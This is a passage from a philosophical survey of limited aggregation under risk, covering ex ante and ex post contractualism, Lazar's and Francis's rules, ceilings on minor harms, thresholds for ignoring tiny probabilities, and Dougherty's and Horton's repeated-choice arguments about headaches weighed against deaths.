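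Steuwer also doubts the hybrid because it has an ex post component, and he thinks the failure of Lazar's ex post principle in Uncertain Rescue casts doubt on any view with such a component. But the hybrid handles that case. Anne, the trapped miner, is 99.9% likely to be alive, so her ex ante interest is 999,000 units and every sore throat is irrelevant to it. The sore throats don't become relevant in the state where she is dead, because the rule tests them against her overall risk and not state by state. The hybrid also handles Desperate Rescue. Anne has a one-in-a-million chance of being alive there, so her interest is 1 unit, and the million people in chronic pain easily outweigh her.

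Steuwer's doubt has more force in Anonymous Rescue, where there is a 50% chance that one unknown person out of 10,000 is alive on a sinking ship. Each of the 10,000 has an ex ante interest of 50 units, to which a sore throat is relevant. If we could instead cure 500,001 sore throats, nobody has a claim, and we should cure the sore throats. If the possible survivor were one known person, no number of sore throats would be enough to justify curing them instead.

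In the version of contractualism in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), people object to a moral rule in light of what it has done to them, and they can complain about the risks it made them live with as well as the harms they suffered. Risk and harm are therefore part of the same complaint, whereas Lazar uses one to establish claims and the other to defeat them.

### Three kinds of strength

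Francis keeps the one-to-one comparison that Lazar gives up, and instead questions the idea that a claim has a single strength. In Aggregate Relevant Claims, the word does three jobs, and Francis gives each a name:

- Aggregative strength is how much a claim weighs when we add up the relevant claims.
- Relevance-retaining strength is how well a claim resists being silenced by stronger claims.
- Irrelevance-making strength is how well a claim silences others.

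Philosophers have usually assumed that a risk serious enough to count against a certain death also makes a broken finger irrelevant, as is true of harms that are certain. Francis argues that a small risk of death counts against a certain death but does not make a broken finger irrelevant. If the risk did not count, we would have to save Ted instead of the 800 New Yorkers. If it made a broken finger irrelevant, we could not drive anyone with a broken finger to hospital, because driving carries a small risk of death.

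Francis calls the resulting rule the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View:

1. Set the aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths of each person's claim equal to the person's expected loss.
2. Set its relevance-retaining strength equal to the worst harm the person might suffer, without discounting.
3. Drop a claim only if its relevance-retaining strength is too low compared with the greatest irrelevance-making strength of any single competing claim.
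4. Add up the aggregative strengths of the remaining claims and choose the option with the larger total.

A New Yorker with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death thus has a claim that weighs 100 units and silences others only as well as a 100-unit claim would, but resists silencing as well as a claim against certain death. The table applies the rule to four cases, with a broken finger at 500 units:

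| Case | Claims that might drop out | Relevance-retaining strength | Strength needed | Relevant totals | Whom we should protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texans | New Yorkers' | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 800 million to 100 million | New Yorkers |
| Ted and the 800 | New Yorkers' | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 800 million to 1 million | New Yorkers |
| Unfair Lottery | Broken fingers | 500 | 9,900 | 0 to 990,000 | Ted |
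| Fair Lottery | Broken fingers | 500 | 0.0001 | 49.5 billion to 990,000 | People with broken fingers |

In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds 99% of the tickets and has a claim of 990,000 units, which makes the broken fingers irrelevant. In Fair Lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each. Someone is just as likely to die, but each ticket holder's claim has an irrelevance-making strength of only 0.01 units, so the broken fingers count. As few as 1,981 of them would outweigh the 99% chance of a death.

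The second step needs repair because it tests relevance only by the worst possible outcome, so a trivial harm becomes fully relevant to death as soon as it has any chance of proving fatal. Suppose each headache has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a fatal stroke that treatment would prevent. Each sufferer's claim then weighs 1.001 units, 1 for the headache and 0.001 for the risk of death. Because the worst outcome is death, no competing claim can exclude it, and a million such claims outweigh one certain death. Almost all of that weight comes from the headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to leave out.

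We could avoid this by testing each possible harm separately. Only the 0.001 units for the risk of death would then count against a certain death. It would take more than a billion sufferers to outweigh that death, and we would expect more than one of them to have a fatal stroke. With Lazar's hybrids, we already test relevance outcome by outcome. Kelleher similarly concluded in 2014 that tiny risks give us reason to speak of relevant goods, as Kamm does, instead of relevant claims.

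### Are small risks always relevant?

The part of the view that Francis most wants to defend is the principle that even a small risk of a harm is always relevant to the certainty of the same harm. The argument for it starts from Ted and the 800 New Yorkers, and replaces death with any harm you like:

1. We should spare 800 randomly chosen New Yorkers the harm instead of sparing Ted the same harm, and the reason is that the New Yorkers have relevant claims.
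2. By the Individualist Restriction, a claim's relevance cannot depend on whether we can satisfy it together with other people's. So each New Yorker's claim would still be relevant if that person alone ran the one-in-ten-thousand risk.
3. By the same restriction, the claim remains relevant if eight million people run the risk together and will all suffer the harm or all escape it.

The third step describes the threat to New York in the Texan case. Anyone who accepts that we should save the 800 and judges claims one person at a time must therefore also count the New Yorkers' claims against the Texans'. The argument relies on the case of a single person at risk, where there is no difference between a lottery and a shared disaster because nobody else's risk can be correlated with that person's.

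Steuwer could reject the first step, since he is willing to defend saving Ted when it is not yet determined who the victims would be. A supporter of the worst-hit rule would agree that we should save the 800 but reject the Individualist Restriction. Lazar reaches the same verdicts as Francis but uses different terms. Under the second hybrid rule, no New Yorker has a claim, but their possible deaths are still relevant and can defeat Ted's claim.

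Francis also appeals to Kamm's idea that we may ignore a claim only if considering it would be disrespectful. It seems disrespectful to tell a dying person that we are weighing other people's headaches against her life, but not to tell the Texans that eight million other people might die. Protecting New York might be wrong, but it would not belittle what the Texans stand to lose.

A relevant risk can still be outweighed. If each of the eight million had only a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, their claims would be relevant to Ted's, but together they would weigh 8 units against his 1,000,000.

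### Letting equal claims cancel out

Victor Tadros's *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019) defends a more cautious way to make room for small claims, using a local test of relevance. Aggregate Relevant Claims uses a global test, on which a claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim plays no part in the decision. On Tadros's test, smaller harms cannot count against preventing a much larger one, but they can counterbalance other reasons for preventing it, and so help to justify not saving the person who faces it.

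Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, explains the difference between the global and local tests with a choice between two hospital wards. In a version adapted to the unit scale, Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has another dying patient and 100 people who will each lose a finger. On the global test, the fingers are irrelevant and we should toss a coin. On the local test, the two deaths cancel out, leaving nothing to weigh against the fingers, so we should help Ward B. If Ward B had no dying patient, we should help Ward A on either test.

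Hart agrees with Tadros about the wards but thinks the local test goes too far, because it would also let one sore throat decide which of two people lives, contrary to Kamm's judgment that we should toss a coin. Hart proposes two standards of relevance, a demanding one for claims that would outweigh a death and an easier one for claims that would break a tie between deaths. Lost fingers can then meet the easier standard, although sore throats do not.

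The local test would improve the ex ante view in some risky choices. Suppose 100 Texans and 100 Californians face certain death, and we can either save the Texans or save the Californians and also remove the threat to New York. If we use ex ante claims and the global test, the New Yorkers' claims of 100 units are irrelevant and we should toss a coin, although 800 expected deaths depend on the result. With the local test, the Texans' and Californians' claims cancel out, so we should save the Californians and remove the threat to New York.

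But if there were 101 Texans, one of them would have no counterpart in California. That person's claim would make the claims of all eight million New Yorkers irrelevant, and we would have to save the Texans. The local test cannot make small risks count against even one certain death, which the original choice between Texas and New York requires.

### Headaches against an unknown death

The rules of Lazar and Francis both allow enough headaches to outweigh a death when the victim is chosen at random from a large population, a result many supporters of limited aggregation will dislike. Suppose one of forty million Californians, chosen at random, will die unless we prevent it, and we could instead cure other people's headaches. Each Californian has an expected loss of 0.025 units, which is too small to make a headache irrelevant. On Francis's view the headaches therefore count, and on Lazar's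 second hybrid nobody has a claim once there are enough headaches. Either way, 1,000,001 headaches outweigh the death. Full aggregation gives the same figure, so in this case limited aggregation protects the victim no more than full aggregation does.

Joe Horton thinks this makes such theories inadequate. As Francis reports the objection, it would be bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over trivial harms but let the same harms outweigh the death of someone unknown, and doing so would undermine the intuition that led people to limited aggregation. Horton also presses an objection from sequences of choices.

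Francis replies that the cases differ morally because a known person who will certainly die without our help has a powerful complaint if we don't save her, and no Californian has a complaint like that before the draw. The Individualist Restriction supports this. One person's one-in-forty-million risk of death cannot make headaches irrelevant, and the restriction implies that this is still true when forty million people each run that risk.

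Francis then uses the screens on which airline passengers watch films to argue that the difference is also intuitive. Factories that make the screens pollute the air, and by one estimate air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The industry accounts for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, the screens cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year. The true figure could be quite different, but very likely at least one person has died so that passengers could watch films. Few people find it obvious that we should stop making the screens.

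If the factories leaked a chemical into the water supply instead of polluting the air, and each year it was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would be much more plausible that we should stop production. Francis concludes that people react differently to known and unknown victims, so letting trivial harms outweigh unknown deaths does not contradict the original intuition.

The example shows that limited aggregation would be very demanding if it treated all deaths alike. It is weaker evidence that knowing who the victims are matters morally, because the two stories differ in other ways. Pollution from one industry mixes with pollution from every other, and nobody can trace a particular death to it, whereas anyone could trace a death to the chemical. In a fairer comparison, the chemical would kill several people a year at random. Many people who are untroubled by the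 pollution would probably still object to the screens in that case.

Rüger's problem of the lost list of children also recurs in the allergy case. If there are enough passengers, Francis's view permits production while nobody knows who has the allergy, but forbids it once a test reveals who does.

Neither Lazar nor Francis claims to have an answer that will satisfy everyone. Lazar advises those who cannot accept the verdict about headaches to adopt the ex post principle and look for another way to permit long series of small risks. Francis says that people who cannot accept it should reject the Individualist Restriction, and challenges them to explain, without that restriction, why a million headaches do not outweigh a life.

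## Capping the value of minor harms or ignoring tiny probabilities

Lazar's hybrid rules and Francis's view both change how we test claims when people face risks instead of certain harms. Another approach builds the priority of life into the values of outcomes and uses expected value theory to handle risk. Expected value theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, on which we choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

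Lazar shows why we can't do this simply by scoring each outcome according to the relevant claims it satisfies. Suppose we can treat either Xavier, who has a 99% chance of a fatal illness, or a billion other people, who have a 10% chance of getting headaches. Treating Xavier is worth 1,000,000 if he is ill. Treating the others is worth 1 for each headache, but only if Xavier is well, because headaches are irrelevant when his life is at stake.

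| | Both ill | Only Xavier ill | Only the others ill | Nobody ill | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9.9% | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | |
| Treat Xavier | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Treat the others | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

(Lazar's preprint gives Xavier's total as 999,000, but its own figures come to 990,000.)

On this scoring, we should treat the headaches solely because of a one-in-a-thousand chance that Xavier doesn't need help. Even if that chance were smaller, a large enough group of people with headaches would still take priority. This is because the headaches count for nothing in the states where Xavier needs help, but their value has no limit in the other states. The state-by-state rule goes wrong in the same way when Anne, the trapped miner, is almost certainly alive.

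Lazar mentions two possible repairs. The first caps the total value of preventing minor harms. The second scores deaths and minor harms separately, and uses minor harms only to choose between options that are equally good at preventing deaths.

### Three answers about risk

Both repairs face an objection that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised against absolute moral prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends it to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. If a life has this priority over headaches, such a theory must also explain what priority a risk to a life has. Huemer considers three answers:

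- Every risk of death has priority over any number of headaches. We could then hardly do anything, since almost every act carries some risk of death.
- Only a certain death has priority. The priority would then make almost no practical difference, since almost nothing is certain.
- A risk of death has priority if its probability is above some threshold.

The third answer conflicts with a principle Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If each of two acts is right whether or not we do the other, then it should be right to do both. But two acts that each carry a risk slightly below the threshold can together carry a risk above it. Huemer thinks the most straightforward solution is to give every reason a finite weight and multiply that weight by the reason's probability, which implies that enough headaches would outweigh a life.

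### A ceiling on the value of curing headaches

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue that people who would always save a life before curing headaches can answer such critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Martin Smith illustrates the idea with a series in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. One headache has a disvalue of 1, two have 1½, three have 1¾, and so on. The total approaches 2 but never reaches it, so if a death has a disvalue of 2, no number of headaches is as bad. Lee-Stronach develops this approach further in *Morality Under Risk* (2018).

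Suppose, to illustrate a ceiling, that n headaches together weigh 1,000n/(n + 1,000) units. Then 1,000 headaches weigh 500 units and 9,000 weigh 900, but no number of headaches weighs as much as 1,000 units. The combined weight of deaths has no ceiling, and we still discount a risk of death by its probability.

| One person's risk of death | Weight | Headaches needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
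| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 112 |
| 1 in 1,500 | 667 | 2,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | No number is enough |

We may therefore drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, but we may not expose anyone to a 1% risk of death to cure headaches, no matter how many. The ceiling also gives the right answer about Xavier, because treating him is worth 990,000 units, while a 10% chance of curing a billion headaches is now worth slightly less than 100.

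The ceiling has to be far below the value of a life to protect people from serious risks. Martin Smith's series and Lee-Stronach's own diagram both put it exactly at the value of a life. A 99% risk of death would then fall just below the ceiling, so enough headaches would outweigh it. This is Huemer's second answer, on which only a certain death has priority.

The ceiling determines both which certain injuries and which risks of death headaches can outweigh, and people may not find one number that suits their judgments about both. With a ceiling of 1,000 units, 1,001 headaches outweigh a broken finger, which weighs 500, even though the cut-off of a hundredth makes a headache irrelevant to a broken finger. Lowering the ceiling to 500 would prevent this, but then no number of headaches could outweigh a one-in-2,000 risk of death.

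One advantage of the ceiling is that it rules out cyclic rankings within a single choice. Lee-Stronach supposes that 1,000 migraines outweigh a life and that ten billion headaches outweigh 1,000 migraines. If no number of headaches outweighs a life, the three judgments form a cycle, so they can't all be true once each option has a numerical value. On the values Lee-Stronach assigns, saving the life ranks first, so the migraines no longer outweigh it.

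### Permissible separately but not together

Huemer's objection to thresholds also applies to the ceiling. Suppose a treatment would cure 3,000 people's headaches but expose a stranger to a one-in-1,500 risk of death. The headaches weigh 750 units and the risk weighs 667, so we may give the treatment. The same is true of a second treatment that would cure another 3,000 people's headaches and expose a different stranger to the same risk. But if we consider both treatments together, the 6,000 headaches weigh only 857 units and the two risks weigh 1,333. The risks' combined weight is above the ceiling, so giving both treatments would be wrong however many headaches they cured.

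A defender can deny that this breaks the Two Rights principle. Once we have given the first treatment, the second adds only 107 units of value, because it takes the number of headaches cured from 3,000 to 6,000. So it is not true that giving the second treatment is right whether or not we give the first.

Huemer anticipates this reply and objects that what we may do would then depend too much on what has happened before. Suppose a jury may convict only if the risk of punishing an innocent person stays below 5%. If its members have already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent, they might have to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure. If we also counted the risks that other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every trial in the country.

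Lee-Stronach recognises a similar problem. A donor can give $1,000 either to a charity that cures headaches or to one that supplies unreliable mosquito nets, which have a 1% chance of saving a life. If saving a life is worth 10 and curing the headaches is worth about 5, the donor should fund the headache cures, since the nets are worth only 0.1. The donor then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured are counted, further cures add only about 0.001, so the donor should fund the nets. If the earlier cures are ignored, the donor should fund headache cures again.

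Restarting the count of cured headaches with every act fails as a general policy, and so does never restarting it. If the count restarts with every act, donors can get around the ceiling by splitting a large donation into smaller ones. On the illustrative formula, curing 10,000 headaches at once is worth 909 units, but curing them in ten batches of 1,000 is worth 5,000. If the count never restarts, the value of curing a headache today depends on how many headaches people have ever cured.

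Lee-Stronach proposes that we consider choices together when the same claims compete in them, even at different times. We count how often we neglect the person with the strongest claim, and start a new count when that person changes. If we repeatedly neglect the same potential malaria victim to cure headaches, the neglect accumulates even if different people receive the aspirin. If someone else is in danger the next time, we start again, because that person was not neglected before.

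This is a sensible answer when one person bears both risks, but it leaves a difficulty when each risk falls on a different person. Since the two treatments endanger different strangers, we could give one after the other. But if a single act would deliver both, we would have to weigh 857 units against 1,333 and refuse, even though the same people would bear the same risks for the same benefits. Lee-Stronach presents the proposal only as a sketch.

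Lee-Stronach's version also brings back the error in Lazar's table. He applies the ceiling when headaches compete with a life, but not when they compete with something trivial such as hangnails. If we don't know whether they compete with a life, he suggests weighting their possible values by probability. But if Xavier turns out to be well, his life doesn't compete with anything, so the value of curing headaches has no ceiling in that state. A 0.1% chance of curing a billion of them is again worth 1,000,000 units, more than Xavier's 990,000. To protect him, we would have to apply the ceiling in every state, including those where nobody's life is in danger.

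### Why should the next headache count for less?

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, accept that capping the value of minor harms looks better than making lives infinitely more important than trivial things, which would mean we could never trade even a tiny risk of death against them. But they argue that the cap creates "myriad problems" of its own.

Martin Smith thinks the most obvious drawback of capping the value of minor harms is that we would have to value different people's well-being differently. On the illustrative formula, curing the thousandth person's headache is worth about a quarter as much as curing the first person's, even though both headaches hurt equally.

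This also makes what we should do depend on people our decision doesn't affect. Suppose we can cure 200 people's headaches by exposing someone to a one-in-10,000 risk of death. The headaches weigh 167 units and the risk 100, so we should cure them. Now suppose that 10,000 people elsewhere also have headaches, which we can't treat. If we count their headaches too, the 200 headaches add only 1.6 units to the total, so we should leave the 200 untreated.

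Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this extends beyond one formula. Given some modest further assumptions, it is inconsistent to hold both that an important good is superior to a trivial one and that we may ignore people whose welfare and existence are the same in both outcomes. A defender of the ceiling could count only the people a choice affects, but then the value of an outcome would depend on which other outcomes we compared it with.

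A ceiling can even lead us to choose an option that is worse for everyone in expectation. Suppose one option gives headaches to 1,000 people drawn at random from a million, and another carries a 1% chance of giving all million a headache. The first option counts as 500 units of harm. The second counts as only about 10 in expectation, because a million headaches together count as 999 units. With the ceiling, we should therefore choose the second, although it raises each person's chance of a headache from 0.1% to 1%. The abstract of a talk at the Australian National University describes a general conflict of this kind between bounded utilities and the ex ante Pareto principle in theories that simply add up well-being.

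Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also reject that principle, but to protect whoever will end up worst off. The ceiling can't be justified that way here, since nobody suffers more than a headache under either option.

Lee-Stronach treats his numbers as representing how a moral theory ranks its priorities, so he could reply that they don't measure how much a headache hurts. This answers the complaint that his view makes the thousandth sufferer's pain matter less in itself. It doesn't help with the 10,000 untreatable headaches or the million people at risk, because the rankings themselves are implausible in those cases.

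### Ignoring sufficiently small risks

The second repair avoids a ceiling by using separate scores. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles, which would please passengers but might cause more pedestrian deaths. The official scores each outcome once for public safety and once for passengers' pleasure, then works out the expected value of each score. The official chooses the option with the higher expected safety score, and considers pleasure only if the options tie on safety. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

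Separate scores work better than treating death as infinitely bad. Martin Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three medicines that would all cure a patient. The first has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second a 1% chance and the third a tiny chance. If death were infinitely bad, all three would have the same infinitely bad expected value, so the doctor could choose any of them. With separate scores, the doctor must choose the safest.

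But the official could never accept the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of pleasure, and nobody could drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache. Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith both respond by proposing a threshold below which we can ignore a risk altogether. Smith calls such a risk de minimis.

Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith justify the threshold differently. Lee-Stronach appeals to our limited time and judgment. An official who investigated every far-fetched possibility would make worse decisions, so we should use whichever threshold would protect the public best if we followed it as a rule. He concedes that this reason might not apply to an agent who could handle extremely small probabilities. Smith thinks even an ideal agent may need a threshold. If we take a remote chance of a crash seriously, a trip to the pharmacy becomes a life-or-death decision, in which the friend's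 headache has no weight.

In Lee-Stronach's example, the threshold changes what the official should do. Raising the speed limit carries a 0.1% chance of a safety loss of 1,000, and keeping it carries a 45% chance of a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so the official should keep the limit. But if the official ignores states less than about a hundredth as likely as the most likely one, the expected loss from raising the limit falls to zero, and the official should raise it. The result would be the same if the loss were a million. The threshold would therefore have to depend on the stakes, as Lee-Stronach allows, because otherwise the official could ignore a 0.1% chance of a disaster however many people it would kill.

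### One outcome or ten?

Thresholds also make our decisions depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Martin Smith describes a pile of ten million identical pills. One would kill a friend who has a headache, and any of the others would cure the headache. If the threshold is one in five million, we may ignore the one-in-ten-million risk and give the friend a pill.

Suppose instead that ten of the pills are poisonous. The chance of handing over one of them is one in a million, which is too large to ignore. But we could treat each poisonous pill as a separate outcome with a probability of one in ten million. Each of the ten outcomes is then below the threshold, so we may hand over a pill. Ordinary expected value theory avoids this problem because ten small terms add up to the same total as one larger term.

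We might combine the probabilities of outcomes that are equally bad. This gives a sensible answer if every poisonous pill would kill one person. But suppose the first would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. The outcomes are no longer equally bad, so we have to consider them separately and can ignore each one because its probability is tiny. We could then hand over a pill in this case but not in the original one, even though this case is more dangerous.

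Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible is no better. Each of the ten million pills, including the harmless ones, then has its own outcome with a probability below the threshold, so we would have to ignore every possible outcome and would have nothing left to calculate.

Lee-Stronach prevents this collapse by comparing each state with the most likely one, as the official does, so at least one state always remains. But which states we can ignore still depends on how we describe them. If we list every pill separately, all ten million outcomes are equally likely and we can't ignore any of them. If we group the harmless pills together, getting any particular poisonous pill is almost ten million times less likely than getting a harmless one, and we can ignore all ten poisonous pills. Martin Smith proves more generally that we can always divide the other outcomes finely enough to make each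 one negligible compared with a chosen outcome.

He proposes that we decide which risks we can ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, and he calls this kind of risk normic risk. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need a special explanation, such as a brake failure or a sudden loss of consciousness. Picking a poisonous pill at random would not, since every pill was equally likely to be picked. On this view, we may ignore the risk of the drive but not the risk of the pill, even if the two are equally probable. We still weigh the risks we can't ignore by their probabilities.

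This solves the problem of division. When we split an outcome into more specific ones, at least one of them is no more abnormal than the original, so we can't make the whole risk disappear by splitting it. But it seems too strict about random risks. If one pill in a trillion were poisonous, picking it would need no special explanation, so we still could not ignore the risk. Since safety comes first, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would then outweigh any number of headaches.

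### Whose chance of death?

Even with a satisfactory threshold, we would have to decide which probability to compare with it. Lee-Stronach points out that the risk to each particular person or group may be small enough to ignore even when the chance that someone is harmed is not. He thinks the idea of priority can't settle which of these probabilities matters. We may have reason to look at particular people if we are concerned about fairness, and at the population as a whole if the danger is widespread, as with a nuclear disaster.

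Ignoring tiny probabilities again requires a choice between ex ante and ex post views. If we ignore probabilities below one in a thousand, we can ignore each New Yorker's risk of dying in the lottery, but not the certainty that 800 of them will die.

Huemer raises a problem for applying the threshold to each individual's risk. A soldier can end a just war in two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer randomly destroy one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of a wrongful death, the soldier would have to destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%.

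With a ceiling on minor harms, we don't have to choose between these probabilities. Deaths have no ceiling, so the expected number of deaths is what matters, however the risk is spread. Destroying a city is far worse than shooting the brother. We should save the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, and protect New York instead of saving the Texans. No number of headaches can outweigh the death of one Californian chosen at random, although enough headaches can on Lazar's second hybrid and Francis's view.

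The ceiling gives this protection regardless of whether any individual's chance of death is trivial. Suppose 39,999 people each face a one-in-forty-million risk of death. Their combined risk weighs slightly less than 1,000 units, and about forty million headaches outweigh it. If one more person joins the group, the total reaches the ceiling and no number of headaches can outweigh it. This violates Francis's Individualist Restriction, since nobody's own risk has changed.

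It also makes the ceiling hard to justify to someone with a headache. Lee-Stronach considers the objection, which he credits to Lazar, that assigning values in this way treats people as containers of value and so neglects the separateness of persons. When one identified person is dying, we can tell each headache sufferer that this person has far more to lose. But in the group of 40,000, nobody has more than 0.025 units at stake, a fortieth of what each headache sufferer would lose.

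## Testing a rule on repeated choices

If the value of curing headaches has a ceiling, we may give two risky treatments separately but not together. We can test any other rule for the same problem by choosing a risk that the rule permits once and checking whether it also permits a whole series of many such risks.

In the earlier choice between curing 2,000 people's headaches and sparing someone else a 1/100,000 risk of death, the headaches weigh 2,000 units and the risk weighs 10, so almost every rule discussed so far lets us cure the headaches. If we face this choice 100,000 times, with different people each time, and cure the headaches each time, the expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are independent, the chance that everyone survives is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63%. After 500,000 choices, that chance is over 99%. Each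 person's own risk is still only 1/100,000, because each is exposed only once.

If a rule permits each choice but forbids the series, it is unclear what someone who faces the choices one at a time should do. If the rule permits the series no matter how long it is, it lets headaches outweigh an almost certain death.

### From a tiny risk to a near-certain death

In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) uses repeated choices to argue that two common beliefs contradict each other. The first, Many-Few, is that we may not give many people small benefits instead of saving someone else's life. The second, Risk Tolerance, is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as when we drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway.

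In the central example, a victim has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die. We can bring a reliable antidote, which is certain to save the victim's life but leaves the headache, or a chancy one, which cures both but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. We may bring the chancy antidote once.
2. If we may bring it once, we may bring it to any sequence of people, one after another.
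3. If we bring it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a certain distribution of benefits and harms, it is wrong to make that distribution nearly certain.

It follows that we may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life, which contradicts Many-Few. The third premise is mathematical, and anyone who thinks a one-in-a-billion risk is too large for the first premise to hold can substitute a smaller risk.

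Alastair Norcross made a similar argument in 1998. He held that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. He also held that these risks are better than five million headaches, since people sensibly run such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller. He concluded that one death is better than five million headaches. His argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, which many supporters of limited aggregation deny. Dougherty relies only on claims about what we may do, and doesn't say which of the two beliefs we should give up.

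The table shows how long a series each rule permits in the example with 2,000 headaches if we decide on the whole series at once. It also shows how the rule avoids Dougherty's contradiction.

| Rule | Longest series it permits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Any length | Many-Few |
| Ex ante view | Any length | Premise 4 |
| Francis's view | Any length | Premise 4 |
| Lazar's second hybrid | Any length | Premise 4 |
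| Lazar's ex post principle | 10 choices | Premise 2 |
| Worst-hit rule | 10 choices | Premise 2 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 units | 99 choices | Premise 2 |
| State-by-state rule | About 530,000 choices | Premise 2 |

On the worst-hit rule, for example, the headaches stop counting once the worst-hit person's claim exceeds 100 units. This takes only 11 choices, which raise the chance of at least one death above 1 in 10,000. The state-by-state rule is far more permissive because it counts every headache in the states where nobody dies, and these states become very unlikely only after several hundred thousand choices.

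### Does repeating a risk make it worse?

Derek Parfit gives a reason to reject the second premise. He writes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it will be taken very many times.

Dougherty thinks this overlooks the independence of the risks. Suppose you leave home on a Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether you should go back depends on the danger and inconvenience that day, not on what you did last week. So it can't be true that you may skip going back this once but not every week. If the convenience of not going back many times isn't worth the combined risk, then the convenience of not going back on any one of those days isn't worth that day's risk.

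Repeated choices are different when one exposure increases the next person's risk. Dougherty imagines a lifeboat that has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and this chance doubles with each additional child. If we may accept only risks below one in 30 million, we may put two children in the boat but not a third. The antidotes don't interact like this, so the billionth recipient faces the same risk as the first.

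This is a good reply to someone who merely feels that one should not push one's luck. It works less well against an ex post theorist, because the argument about the gas assumes that conveniences and risks can both be added up, and she denies that headaches add up to anything that could outweigh a death. But she still has to tell someone bringing the antidotes one at a time when to stop, and the eleventh or the millionth patient can fairly ask why earlier patients should affect whether she is treated.

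Supporters of the ex ante view accept the whole series and deny the fourth premise, because they think a known victim has a far stronger claim than an unknown one. Dougherty points out that with an infinite sequence of patients, the probability that one in every billion dies is exactly 1, so it doesn't help to object that near certainty falls short of certainty.

Dougherty objects to the ex ante view with another case involving a giant roulette wheel. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and the wheel will distribute whatever antidotes we make. We can make a billion vials that save lives but don't cure headaches, or 999,999,999 vials that do both. With the second option, one person is certain to die. Each person's expected loss from that option is 0.001 units and the expected gain is almost 1, so the ex ante view permits it. Dougherty finds this unacceptable, but concedes that the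 objection won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition. The ex ante theorist can give the same answer as in the case of the opaque glass boxes, since all billion people would choose the second option for themselves.

We might also avoid the conflict by saying that everyday acts carry no objective risk, because the laws of physics already settle what will happen. We could then accept Many-Few and still permissibly drive our friends to the airport. Dougherty replies that even if the drive were permissible, we would be to blame for it, because blame depends on our evidence. If no solution works, we have to revise one of the two beliefs, and we have reason to doubt both. People are equally bad at imagining a billion headaches and a one-in-a-billion risk, and they have a motive to excuse risks they already take.

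### A corridor with a billion buttons

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, goes further and argues that the only plausible response to the problem of risk is to accept full aggregation. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out three arguments of Horton's, which use the same three cases. Horton's numbers are "a zillion", for which a billion will do here:

- In the first case, you can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone else will die.
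- In the second, snapping your fingers cures a billion headaches, but one random member of another group of a billion people will die.
- In the third, you walk down a corridor past a billion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, a machine draws one ticket and kills its holder, if it has one.

Pressing one button has the same effects as snapping your fingers in the first case, a gain of 1 unit against an expected loss of 0.001. If you press them all, every ticket has a holder and one person is certain to die, exactly as in the second case. The three arguments differ in what they assume about the first two cases and in the principle that links them:

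| Argument | First case | Second case | Principle about choice over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You may snap | You must not | If you may make each choice in a series, you may choose the outcome of making them all |
| 2 | You must snap | You may refuse | If you must make each choice, you must choose the outcome of making them all |
| 3 | You must snap | You must not | If you must make each choice, you may choose the outcome of making them all |

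In each argument, the principle and the verdict about the first case together imply a verdict about the second case that limited aggregation is supposed to rule out. The third principle is the weakest, since either of the others implies it. But the third argument relies on the strongest verdicts about the cases, so someone who thinks we may, but need not, cure a headache at a tiny risk to a stranger only has to answer the first argument.

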